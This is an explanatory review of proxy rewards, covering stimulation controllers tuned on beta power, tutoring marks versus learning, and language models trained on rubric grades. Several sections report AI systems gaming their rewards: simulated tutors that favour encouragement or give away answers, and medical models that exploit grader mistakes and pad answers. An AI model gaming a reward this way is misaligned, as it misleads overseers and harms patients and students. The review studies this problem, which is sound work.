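Most research on learned stimulation controllers uses computer models of the basal ganglia instead of patients. In some of these models, researchers can calculate an error index, the proportion of signals from the brain's cortex that simulated neurons in the thalamus respond to wrongly. The thalamus is a relay station that receives output from the basal ganglia. The index distinguishes simulated healthy brains from simulated Parkinsonian ones, but nobody can measure it in a living person because the signals arriving from the cortex are unknown.

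Hsu, Gao and Pajic (2024), in *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, delivered random pulses to one of these models and found a correlation of 0.866 between beta power and the error index. Beta power therefore accounts for about 75% of the variance in the model's outcome, compared with 17 to 20% of the variance in motor severity across real patients. The comparison is loose because the two figures describe different outcomes, but the difference is not surprising, since one small simulated circuit generates both beta power and the errors, and the simulation does not include walking, sleep or tremor.

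Even with such a close correlation, higher reward did not always mean fewer errors. Hsu and colleagues trained a controller that chose one of 13 pulse frequencies, from 0 to 180 pulses per second, every two seconds. Its reward penalised beta power and higher pulse frequencies. Two rival algorithms earned high rewards but made relatively many errors. Among the versions of the researchers' own algorithm, the one that made the fewest errors did not earn the most reward. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the imperfect correlation and the penalty on frequency.

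Hsu and colleagues also compared their controller with ordinary stimulation at a fixed 90 pulses per second, the learned controller's average rate. The learned controller lowered beta power further, to about the level of the healthy model. They take this as a sign of better treatment, but the difference in the error index, their own measure of the outcome, was negligible.

The penalty on frequency was a more serious danger. Hsu and colleagues tried eight sizes of penalty and used the error index to choose between them. With the three largest, the controller never settled at an acceptable error rate. With the largest, its average frequency was about 9 pulses per second, so it had learned to keep the stimulator nearly off. The researchers could reject these settings because the simulation gave them the true outcome, but in treatment they would have had to learn the outcome from the patient.

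Later simulation studies have mostly dropped the error index because it is unavailable in patients. *Neurophysiologically Realistic Environment for Comparing Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Algorithms* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for training and comparing controllers. It adds many real-world difficulties missing from earlier models, such as electrodes that shift or gradually conduct less well. The learning algorithm that the Duke team used reduced beta power by 73% in the simplest version of the benchmark but by only 6% in the version with these changes over time. However, the standard reward penalizes beta power and energy, and the benchmark scores controllers on the same two quantities, so a controller that suppressed beta power without helping the patient would still score well.

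Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, go furthest in treating low beta power as the goal. Their controller chooses among 31 combinations of frequency and current, and its reward gives beta power by far the largest weight. In their model, beta power is 896,000 units in the Parkinsonian state and 348,000 in the healthy one. Standard stimulation lowers it to 361,000, and their controller lowers it to 189,951. They present this as the best result for the patient, although it is 45% below the healthy level. Because beta activity has a normal role in movement, a controller designed to restore health would have stopped much earlier.

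In *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025) based their controller's reward mainly on a signal related to beta power: the strength of activity at 1 to 20 cycles per second in the inputs to one group of neurons. The controller reduced this activity to 43% below the healthy level. Beta power was not in the reward, but it also fell, to slightly below the healthy level. The controller used 31% less power than standard stimulation.

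Carter and colleagues chose signals that an implant could obtain from a living brain so that training could continue after surgery. They envision a device that adapts to each patient and "requires no additional tuning from a neurologist". In the Duke study, clinicians screened every policy before long testing and patients rated every session. Only those ratings and symptom measurements revealed the problem with the policy that ranked second on reward, and a device that kept training on its own would collect neither. Gupta and colleagues offer a partial safeguard that lets a patient veto an uncomfortable setting. In a simulated test, the controller settled on its next-best option within 36 one-second rounds. But a veto helps only if the patient notices the harm and can connect it to the stimulator.

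## Does a correct answer during practice show that a student has learned?

Graded correctness seems a safer proxy than beta power because it samples an ability that students want. People take a probability course partly to become able to solve probability problems, whereas patients don't have brain surgery for the sake of a quieter rhythm in the basal ganglia. But practice often comes with support that students won't have later, such as hints or a run of nearly identical problems. In the North Carolina State course, the correlation between marks and learning gains stayed below 0.2 every year. In a Turkish high school, a chatbot raised practice grades by almost half and lowered grades on a later unaided exam by a sixth.

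### Performance and learning

Psychologists use "performance" for what people can do during practice or immediately afterwards, and "learning" for lasting changes that let them remember a skill and use it in new situations. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of experiments and conclude that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. Sometimes the conditions that cause the most errors in practice produce the most learning.

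In a 2007 experiment, Rohrer and Taylor taught people to calculate the volumes of four unfamiliar solid shapes. One group solved four problems on each shape before starting the next, while the other solved the problems in a mixed order. Both groups took a test a week later.

| Order of practice | Correct during practice | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One shape at a time | 89% | 20% |
| Mixed | 60% | 63% |

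Someone who has just found the volume of a wedge three times can solve the fourth problem by putting new numbers into the same formula. On the test, people had to remember which formula went with which shape, and only the mixed group had practised this. An automatic grader gives a point for a correct practice answer whether the student remembered the formula or reused it from the previous problem.

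Suppose a tutoring program could choose the order of 16 such problems and earned a point for each correct answer. It would average about 14 points by grouping the problems by shape and fewer than 10 by mixing them. Training the program to earn points would therefore favour grouping, even though it left students able to solve less than a third as many problems a week later as mixing did.

The same reversal occurs with physical skills. In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned to knock over small wooden barriers in three different sequences, with 18 attempts at each. Those who practised one sequence at a time were faster during practice. Those who practised in random order were generally faster when tested ten minutes and ten days later, especially when the test was also in random order.

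Performance can also look the same when learning differs. Soderstrom and Bjork describe high school students who studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups did almost equally well on a test straight afterwards, but a week later the students who had spread out their study remembered more. Optimising a program for the immediate score would therefore not lead it to favour either schedule.

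The experiments show that a change in how people practise can raise their marks and reduce what they retain. But errors are not useful in themselves. A student who fails every problem because the course is far too hard earns a poor mark and probably learns little.

That matters a great deal for a proxy reward because a tutoring policy changes how people practise. In Rohrer and Taylor's study, the group with the higher practice score did far worse on the test, even though the people who got more practice problems right within each group may well have done better. A school that always taught in the same way could find a substantial correlation between marks and exam results, but that correlation would not show what happens when software starts to vary the teaching. Medicine has the same problem with markers that predict which patients will do well but not which drugs will help them.

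### Marks and learning gains in North Carolina

The teaching did vary at North Carolina State, where the tutor's policy for choosing between unaided work, hints and full solutions on the 12 problems differed from year to year. Gao and colleagues report that all 1,288 students read the textbook, took a first test of 14 problems without feedback, used the tutor, and then took a second test of 20 problems. Fourteen of the problems on the second test had the same structure as those on the first, and the other six were new problems that required several principles at once.

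With each test score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the learning gain is

(post − pre) / √(1 − pre)

A student who scores 0.5 on the first test and 0.7 on the second has a gain of 0.2 / √0.5, or about 0.28. The division compensates for students with high first scores having less room to improve. A student who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 improves by half as many points but has a gain of 0.1 / √0.2, or about 0.22.

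Gao and colleagues report an ordinary correlation and a rank correlation between the total mark and the learning gain for each academic year.

| Academic year | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.033 | 0.082 |
| Second | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Third | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| Fourth | 0.154 | 0.161 |
| Fifth | 0.183 | 0.103 |

All ten figures are positive, so the association is probably real, unlike the unstable negative correlations in the stimulation study. But it is very weak. Even in the fifth year, marks accounted for only about 3% of the variance in learning gains. That year had 140 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.34. The five ordinary correlations average 0.13. At that level, if marks and gains both follow bell curves, the student with more marks in a random pair has the larger gain about 54% of the time.

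Gao and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which gives an answer the same marks with or without a hint, and gives zero whenever the software displays the solution, even if the student could have solved the problem alone. The total therefore depends partly on the software's choices. If it chose among the three options at random, students would be shown four solutions on average, and most would be shown between two and six. Two equally able students could score several points apart because one was shown more solutions.

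The gain formula probably contributes as well. A student's largest possible gain is √(1 − pre), which is 0.71 for someone who starts at 50% and 0.32 for someone who starts at 90%. The second student will likely earn nearly all the marks during practice but can't have a large gain. Marks depend heavily on what students already knew, while the gain is meant to measure how much they learned.

Noise may partly explain why the correlations are weak, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. A learning gain is the difference between scores on two fairly short tests, and luck affects both. But even if luck accounted for half of the variance in gains and 30% of the variance in marks, which is a lot, a perfect underlying relationship would still produce a correlation of about 0.59.

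### What training on these marks would encourage

Under this rule, a policy that tries to maximise the total mark will tend to offer hints. If a student solves half of the problems alone and three-quarters with hints, offering hints every time earns 9 points out of 12, having the student work alone earns 6, and displaying every solution earns nothing.

A policy that accounts for later problems might still show a solution early on, because studying it could help the student solve them. Showing the solution to the first problem gives up 0.75 points, so it increases total points only if it raises the student's chance of success on each of the other 11 problems by more than about 7 percentage points. Showing the solution to the last problem can never increase the total, even if the student needs it for the exam, because points are awarded only during practice.

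This deduction from the scoring rule doesn't establish what happened in the course. In the fifth year, Gao and colleagues tested three trained policies and one that chose at random. In several of their tests, a method meant to pick the best policy from old records picked one whose average learning gain was 41% below that of the best available. But they don't publish the average mark and the average gain for each policy, so readers can't check whether the policy that earned the most marks taught the most.

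### A chatbot that raised practice grades

In an experiment in Turkey, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then tested them without it (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions.

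One group of students practised without AI, a second used an ordinary chatbot called GPT Base, and a third used GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers.

Students who practised with GPT Base earned practice grades 48% higher than those who practised without AI, but scored 17% lower on the unaided exam. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127%, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had practised on their own.

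Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base tried to use it as a "crutch". Their practice grades measured how well they did with the chatbot's help, while the exam measured how well they did alone. The results resemble reward hacking, in that the proxy (practice grades) rose while the outcome (exam grades) fell below its level under the reference condition. They are not reward hacking in the strict sense, because nobody had trained the chatbot to raise practice grades.

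Practice grades were just as misleading about GPT Tutor, although it did little harm. A school that chose by those grades would have picked GPT Tutor and expected a very large improvement, but the exam showed none. The school would also have ranked GPT Base above ordinary practice, even though students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam than those who practised without it.

Students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. Soderstrom and Bjork found this to be a common error, because learners tend to take easy progress in practice as evidence that they will remember the material.

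The trial covered one subject at one school and used a model that is now three years old. A better model would make fewer mistakes, which might reduce any harm from wrong explanations. But it would also give students more correct answers to copy, which would raise practice grades further. The exam came soon after the practice, so the trial provides little evidence about what students remembered months later. Experiments on mixed and spaced practice suggest that delaying the test can change which method looks best.

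Help during practice can improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, compared hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, and no help. The average learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help. The gains from ChatGPT's hints and the human tutors' hints did not differ significantly. But a hint can also let a student answer correctly without learning, and a mark for the final answer doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

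### Do other studies find the same gap?

Students who do better work with an AI tool do not always do better without it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (March 2026), identified only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800. AI tools significantly improved students' work on mathematics practice, programming and writing while the students could use them. When researchers assessed students without the tools, the effects were mixed. Tools designed for teaching, such as chatbots that explain steps instead of supplying answers, looked more promising than general-purpose ones.

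An update that November, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford's AI Hub for Education, 2026), raised the number of causal papers to 52. It reports that only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in US schools, and it warns against applying the findings broadly. Schwartz (2026), covering the update for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, says that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats.

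In January 2026, the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies, and they clearly showed that AI without guardrails was bad for learning. After reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, he saw "some cause for optimism" (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*). Effects still differ a lot between tools. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle school students with mathematics and another that reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades.

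Averages across the wider literature cannot safely settle the disagreement. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All of them reached a positive conclusion, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

In the causal studies, students often do better work with an AI tool, but this does not reliably predict better work without it. A correct answer during practice is therefore an unreliable measure of learning. The studies do not show that AI help generally makes students learn less, so the 17% loss in Turkey should not be taken as typical.

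### When students and teachers respond to the mark

Students in these experiments could rely on help without meaning to cheat. But some students deliberately exploit a tutoring program's feedback to get answers accepted, which researchers call gaming the system. They click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or enter one number after another until the program accepts one.

In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues published observations of students using mathematics tutoring software in class. Students who gamed the software more often tended to score lower on the test afterwards, with a correlation of −0.38. Frequent gamers learned about two-thirds as much as students who used the software properly, after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge and general academic ability.

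Gaming may not have caused all of that loss. A student who is already struggling has more reason to click through the hints, and would probably have learned less anyway. Baker's group also found some students who gamed the tutor and still did well. Either way, gaming makes the mark a less reliable sign of learning, because it produces correct answers from students who don't understand them.

A chatbot makes this easier, since a student can ask it for the answer. According to FutureEd, an education policy centre, the AI company Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use its chatbot to get answers.

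Automated training could make gaming worse without anyone intending it. If a student clicks through hints to the answer, a rule like the one in North Carolina awards a point, and the policy becomes more likely to offer that student hints. The student then has more chances to do the same thing, and the total mark rises as the policy and the student adapt to each other.

Teachers also respond to marks when their school's reputation or funding depends on them. In 1991 the testing researcher Daniel Koretz and colleagues published a study of a large US school district that had switched commercial tests. In the first year of the new test, third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year. By the fourth year they had returned to the old level, which looked like a recovery.

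The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had four years earlier, when teachers were preparing their classes for that test. Unfamiliarity with a new format could explain the first fall, but not why scores on the old test dropped while scores on the new one rose. The most likely explanation is that teachers had shifted their effort from the old test to the new one, and that part of each high score reflected preparation for that particular test.

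A later test taken without help is much better evidence of learning than a practice mark, but it can lose some of that value once people have a reason to prepare for that particular test. In the early 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on the state's own test. Koretz and Barron found that fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's scores on a national test with no such consequences did not improve. Campbell had predicted this corruption, and in Kentucky it affected formal exams that pupils took without help.

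### When a practice mark is good evidence

A fair defense of grading practice by correctness is that most of these failures come from the conditions of practice. A practice problem works like a short exam if the student works without help, has not seen a similar problem for some time and has to decide which method to use.

Rohrer and Taylor's figures support this. The mixed group got 60% right in practice and 63% right a week later, so the practice score closely predicted the later score for the group as a whole. The other group scored 69 percentage points higher in practice than it did a week later.

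In 2009, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger used records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, to predict how students would do on a state exam. Their predictions improved when they considered how many hints and attempts students had needed, as well as whether their answers were correct.

This is a good argument for using the mark to measure students, but a weaker one for optimising it. Predicting who will do well on an exam is easier than predicting who will improve, since a student who starts strong will tend to score well on everything. A forecast can also fail when software changes the practice to raise the mark. If a policy could choose the problems as well as the help, it could earn more points from unaided work by setting easier problems or repeating the same type. Spacing and variety make the mark informative only if the policy can't remove them.

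Even so, a better scoring rule would change what the policy learns. If the North Carolina tutor awarded points only for unaided answers, hints would raise the score only by improving the student's later unaided work. For a student who solves half of the problems alone, displaying the first solution would lower the expected score on that problem by half a point, but would make up for it if it raised later success by about 5 percentage points per problem. This is closer to how a teacher would decide, although the policy would still never offer help on the last problem.

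The tutor's logs already record the type of help and the result for each problem, so a researcher could make a first check by correlating students' success rates on the unaided problems with their learning gains. If the correlation rose well above 0.18, the scoring rule would largely explain the original low figure. If it stayed low, even unaided answers to these 12 problems would be a poor measure of how much a student had learned.

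## What do tutors and medical assistants learn when trained on automated grades?

The North Carolina course records don't show which habits the tutor's marks encouraged. Simulations provide some of this information because researchers can log every choice a simulated tutor makes. In two simulation studies, tutors trained on automated scores learned to praise students instead of teaching them, or to tell them the answer. Language models trained on medical checklists learned to write long answers that earned more points but that other language models judged to be worse advice. The one trial with real students went better, but its tutor had few ways to raise its score without teaching.

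### A tutor that learned to encourage

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a Python programming course that covers 27 concepts and has struggling, average and advanced students. At each step the tutor chooses one of eight actions, ranging from a word of encouragement to a challenge problem. The simulation then updates the student's engagement and mastery. Encouragement can raise engagement by 0.8 points, more than any other action, but it never raises mastery.

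The study compared four tutors. One was rewarded only for engagement and another only for mastery. The third's reward was weighted 50% on mastery, 30% on engagement and 20% on choosing suitable actions. The fourth had the same reward as the third but also had to follow two rules. It could not teach a concept until the student knew the prerequisites, and its actions had to require a minimum amount of thinking, on average, over every ten steps. Each tutor taught 30 sessions of 150 steps.

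| Tutor | Steps spent on encouragement | Mastery gain, struggling students | Mastery gain, advanced students | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.645 |
| Mixed reward | 32.6% | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.105 |
| Mixed reward with rules | 12.2% | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.102 |

The engagement-only tutor used encouragement in about 25% of its steps, twice the rate expected if it had chosen among the eight actions at random, and gave challenge problems in only 1.3%. The mixed-reward tutor used encouragement more than any other tutor, even though mastery had the largest weight in its reward.

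Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement is a dependable source of reward when other actions bring small or uncertain gains in mastery. Their scaling makes this more likely than the weights alone would, because they multiplied engagement by 3 and mastery by 100 before applying the weights. One encouragement can therefore earn 0.3 × 3 × 0.8, or 0.72 points. Even the mastery-only tutor raised mastery, summed over all the concepts, by only about 0.003 per step, which would be worth about 0.16 points under the mixed reward. The comparison is rough because other actions also earn points for engagement, but mastery clearly did not have half of the influence, despite its 50% weight.

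None of this explains why the engagement-only tutor used encouragement less often than the mixed-reward one. It relied more on hints, which made up another 26.8% of its steps. The study tried only one set of reward weights, so it may not mean much which of the two used encouragement more.

Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that their version of encouragement is a worst case. In a real classroom, well-timed encouragement may keep a struggling student working. The experiment is good evidence of what a learning system does when an action raises the proxy without improving the outcome, but it doesn't measure how often real encouragement fails to help students.

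### What the severity index measures

The last column of the table is the study's Reward Hacking Severity Index, which multiplies two numbers:

index = (the tutor's total reward ÷ the highest total reward of any tutor) × violation score

The violation score depends on how often the tutor broke three requirements. Over each run of ten steps, students had to make measurable progress and the tutor's actions had to be demanding enough. The tutor's reward for engagement also could not get too far ahead of its reward for mastery. The score is the square root of the average of the three squared rates. The engagement-only tutor broke the requirements 54%, 71% and 68% of the time, which gives a violation score of 0.645. It also earned the highest reward, so its index is 0.645 too.

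Adding the rules to the mixed reward lowered the index from 0.317 to 0.102, but the requirement for demanding actions, which counts toward the index, is one of the rules that the software enforced on that tutor. The tutor therefore rarely broke it (5.8% of the time, compared with 58% for the mixed-reward tutor without rules), and its score on this rule mostly reflects whether the enforcement works.

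Dropping that requirement and recalculating the index from the published figures gives the mixed-reward tutor a score of 0.32 without the rules and 0.12 with them, so most of the improvement remains. However, the mastery-only tutor's index falls to 0.09, which makes it the best of the four.

Because of the first half of the formula, a tutor that earns half as much reward has half the index, even if it breaks the requirements just as often. The tutors also earned their totals under different reward formulas, so dividing one total by another does not give a fair comparison.

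The index also does not measure harm to learning, and the study had no reference policy to compare the tutors with. Students of the rule-following tutor gained slightly more mastery than students of the mixed-reward tutor, but the difference was not statistically significant for any kind of student. The study's clearest result is therefore the tutors' choice of actions, which can be measured without the index.

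### A tutor that gave away the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used a reward closer to what a teacher wants. They trained a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to tutor a second language model that played the student. The problems were mathematical and hard enough that the student model solved each one at most 60% of the time on its own. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student model attempted the problem several times, and other language models judged the teaching. The reward was

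*r* = *r*_sol + λ(*r*_ped − 1)

Here *r*_sol is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. The teaching score *r*_ped is 1 if the conversation passes every judgement, and 0 if the tutor is judged even once to have given away the answer or been unhelpful. λ is therefore the penalty for bad teaching.

Suppose students succeed on 95% of attempts when the tutor tells them the answer and 40% when it gives hints. If each success earns a reward of 1, telling earns an average of 0.95 and hinting earns 0.40. A penalty of 0.75 for telling the answer lowers its average reward to 0.20, so hinting becomes the better choice.

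The researchers trained a separate tutor for each of several fines and tested them on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

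The tutor gave away the answer in nine out of ten conversations when it was trained with no penalty for doing so. Tutors trained with little or no penalty did this even when instructed not to. Some stated the solution outright, and others left the student only a last step such as "2+3=?".

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off curve that lets a designer choose how much student success to give up for better teaching. The tutor trained with a penalty of 1.25 did better on both measures than the one trained with a penalty of 1, so the curve is not smooth. Even with a penalty of 0.5, the tutor helped the student more than the untrained model did and gave away fewer answers.

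A penalty of 1 or more should remove any incentive to give away the answer. The student's success rate cannot exceed 1, so a conversation that the judges reject can never score higher than one they accept. Yet the tutors trained with penalties of 1 and 1.25 still gave away the answer in 15 to 18% of test conversations. A different language model judged the test conversations, and it may have rejected some that the training judges would have accepted.

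A more basic limitation is that the student model could not learn. It was a fixed program that could draw on the whole conversation when it answered, much like the Turkish students who solved practice problems with a chatbot open. Its success rate measures how useful the conversation was as a source of answers. The trade-off curve therefore compares two proxies, neither of which measures how much a real student learns. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that measuring learning properly would require a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned, and that they have not tried the tutor with real students.

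Newer work has made both the simulated students and the grading more elaborate. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated student a record of the skills it had mastered, along with traits such as attention and perseverance. A judge model scored each conversation on eight aspects of teaching, including accuracy, adapting to the student and emotional support. The trained tutor did better than every other openly available model they tested, but the test also relied on a trained judge model, so it would have counted exploiting the judge's mistakes as good teaching.

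### A trial in ten Taipei schools

Testing a tutor on people takes much longer. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reported a trial in which high school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course. The team included Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had worked on the Turkish chatbot trial. All the students used the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed series of practice problems that went from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem.

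Grades for correctness would have been almost useless as a signal here. Students rarely solved a problem on the first attempt and had to solve it before moving on, so everyone ended up with the same marks. Instead, a language model estimated how many serious attempts each student had needed, ignoring changes such as typo fixes. It also rated the student's conversations with the chatbot, giving more credit for asking why a line of code worked than for asking for the answer.

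The algorithm used these signals to estimate the student's initial performance, speed of learning, and the level the student could eventually reach. It then simulated many possible series of problems, picked the one with the best predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in it. After the student solved that problem, the algorithm updated its estimates and planned again. Its proxy reward was therefore a forecast of the student's performance.

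Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices, and people graded it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. A gain of that size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

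Chung and colleagues equate the overall gain with six to nine months of schooling. Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". It depends on how much students normally learn in a year, which varies a lot between countries.

This proxy led to better exam results when others did not, plausibly because the algorithm had so little freedom. It could only choose among four levels of difficulty. It could not give hints or answers, so it could not raise its marks by offering more help, as the tutor in North Carolina could. Every student also had to solve at least two very hard problems, two hard ones and two of medium difficulty in each part of the course.

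Extra practice time may also explain the gain. Students in both groups completed almost the same number of problems but, according to The Hechinger Report, the personalised group practised for about an hour on each part of the course and the other group for half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues found that time and number of attempts could statistically account for nearly all of the gain. They do not call this proof, because they did not randomly assign students to practise for longer.

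The trial also does not show whether the richer signals were necessary, because the comparison group had a fixed series of problems. A simpler algorithm that adapted to the number of wrong answers might have done as well. The students were volunteers working towards a certificate they could use in college applications, and many had highly educated parents. Less motivated students might respond differently to harder problems. Even so, the trial is the strongest evidence among these studies that a system can optimise a computed signal and also improve what students can do on their own.

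### How a written rubric becomes a reward

Python exercises and mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check, but a parent's question about a sick baby does not. To train language models on such questions, developers use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, each list written for one question. The rubric for the parent's question might include "advises the parent to seek urgent care", "explains how to take a temperature" and "mentions signs of dehydration".

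A second language model, the grader, reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion in a rubric. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, and the reward is the points the answer earns divided by the total available. An answer that earns 12 out of 20 points has a reward of 0.6. If the rubric also lists faults, such as recommending a dangerous dose, the answer earns points for each fault it avoids. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

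A rubric is easier to inspect than a single score, because a developer can see which points an answer earned. But the grader can mistakenly award points, and an answer can earn every point and still be bad if the rubric leaves out something important.

### Credit for things the answer did not say

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the graders' mistakes. They trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, in others. A panel of three much more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

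Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit from its grader. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The table gives the weighted share of new credit that was wrong.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
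| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical assistant's training with the automated grader, about two-thirds of its apparent new progress was not real. Models two and four times as large showed the same pattern.

A developer who had tested the cheap grader before training might have found it acceptable, because it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria when grading the untrained model's medical answers. But training reinforces any answer that earns credit, including those credited by mistake, so the model increasingly gave answers that the grader misjudged. Laidlaw and colleagues' definitions describe the same problem.

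With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, even after the model had started to get worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

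Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out, such as a reason for its advice.
- In 29%, the grader accepted a related idea, or an answer on the right general topic, in place of the specific point.

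The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the cheaper one made about seven times as many mistakes. The model kept finding more places where the same grading mistakes raised its grade, so it did not need a new trick for each stage.

The researchers also found a warning sign that does not depend on another grader. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric requires. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

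All of these error rates depend on the panel, whose members are also language models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel members agreed with human experts about as much as experts agree with one another. But language models may share blind spots, and a mistake that all three members missed would not appear in the figures. A language model also described the cause of each wrong credit, so the breakdown into three causes is approximate.

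### Higher scores and worse answers

Better grading solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained medical model with answers from the model trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer for 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for accuracy, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

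Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics explains this result. About 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing facts worth mentioning is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Training on such a rubric rewards a model for adding material but does little to reward checking it. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the model with more weight on faults.

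*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found an even sharper contrast and proposed a different cause. The study trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists for each question, the same type of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by practising clinicians and never used in training, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the person asking. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

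One test question was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters, or about 1,800 words, and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek medical care in a long text. In another case, advice to call the emergency services first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

The study traces the problem to how the reward adds up points. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight, and one of them is to send the parent to hospital. An answer that does so and meets seven other criteria earns 0.40. An answer that never mentions the hospital but meets 12 of the easier criteria earns 0.60. Deciding to send the parent to hospital takes medical judgement, but it earns the same single point as a reminder to drink fluids, which takes almost none.

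The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless rewording.

To test their explanation, they kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the points were combined. In one version, they grouped the criteria, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. Appropriateness after training was 34.9, compared with 26.0 under the original scoring. In another version, the grader read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, which raised appropriateness to 36.7. Shortening the answers by 42% had almost no effect, so length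 alone did not explain the lower score.

This is better causal evidence than Mahmoud and colleagues had, because the researchers changed one thing and retrained the model. But the changes recovered only about a third of the 28 points lost in ordinary rubric training. Missing criteria could explain some of the remaining loss. The study's own method, which rewrites the groups and adds a description of what would make an answer fail, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model.

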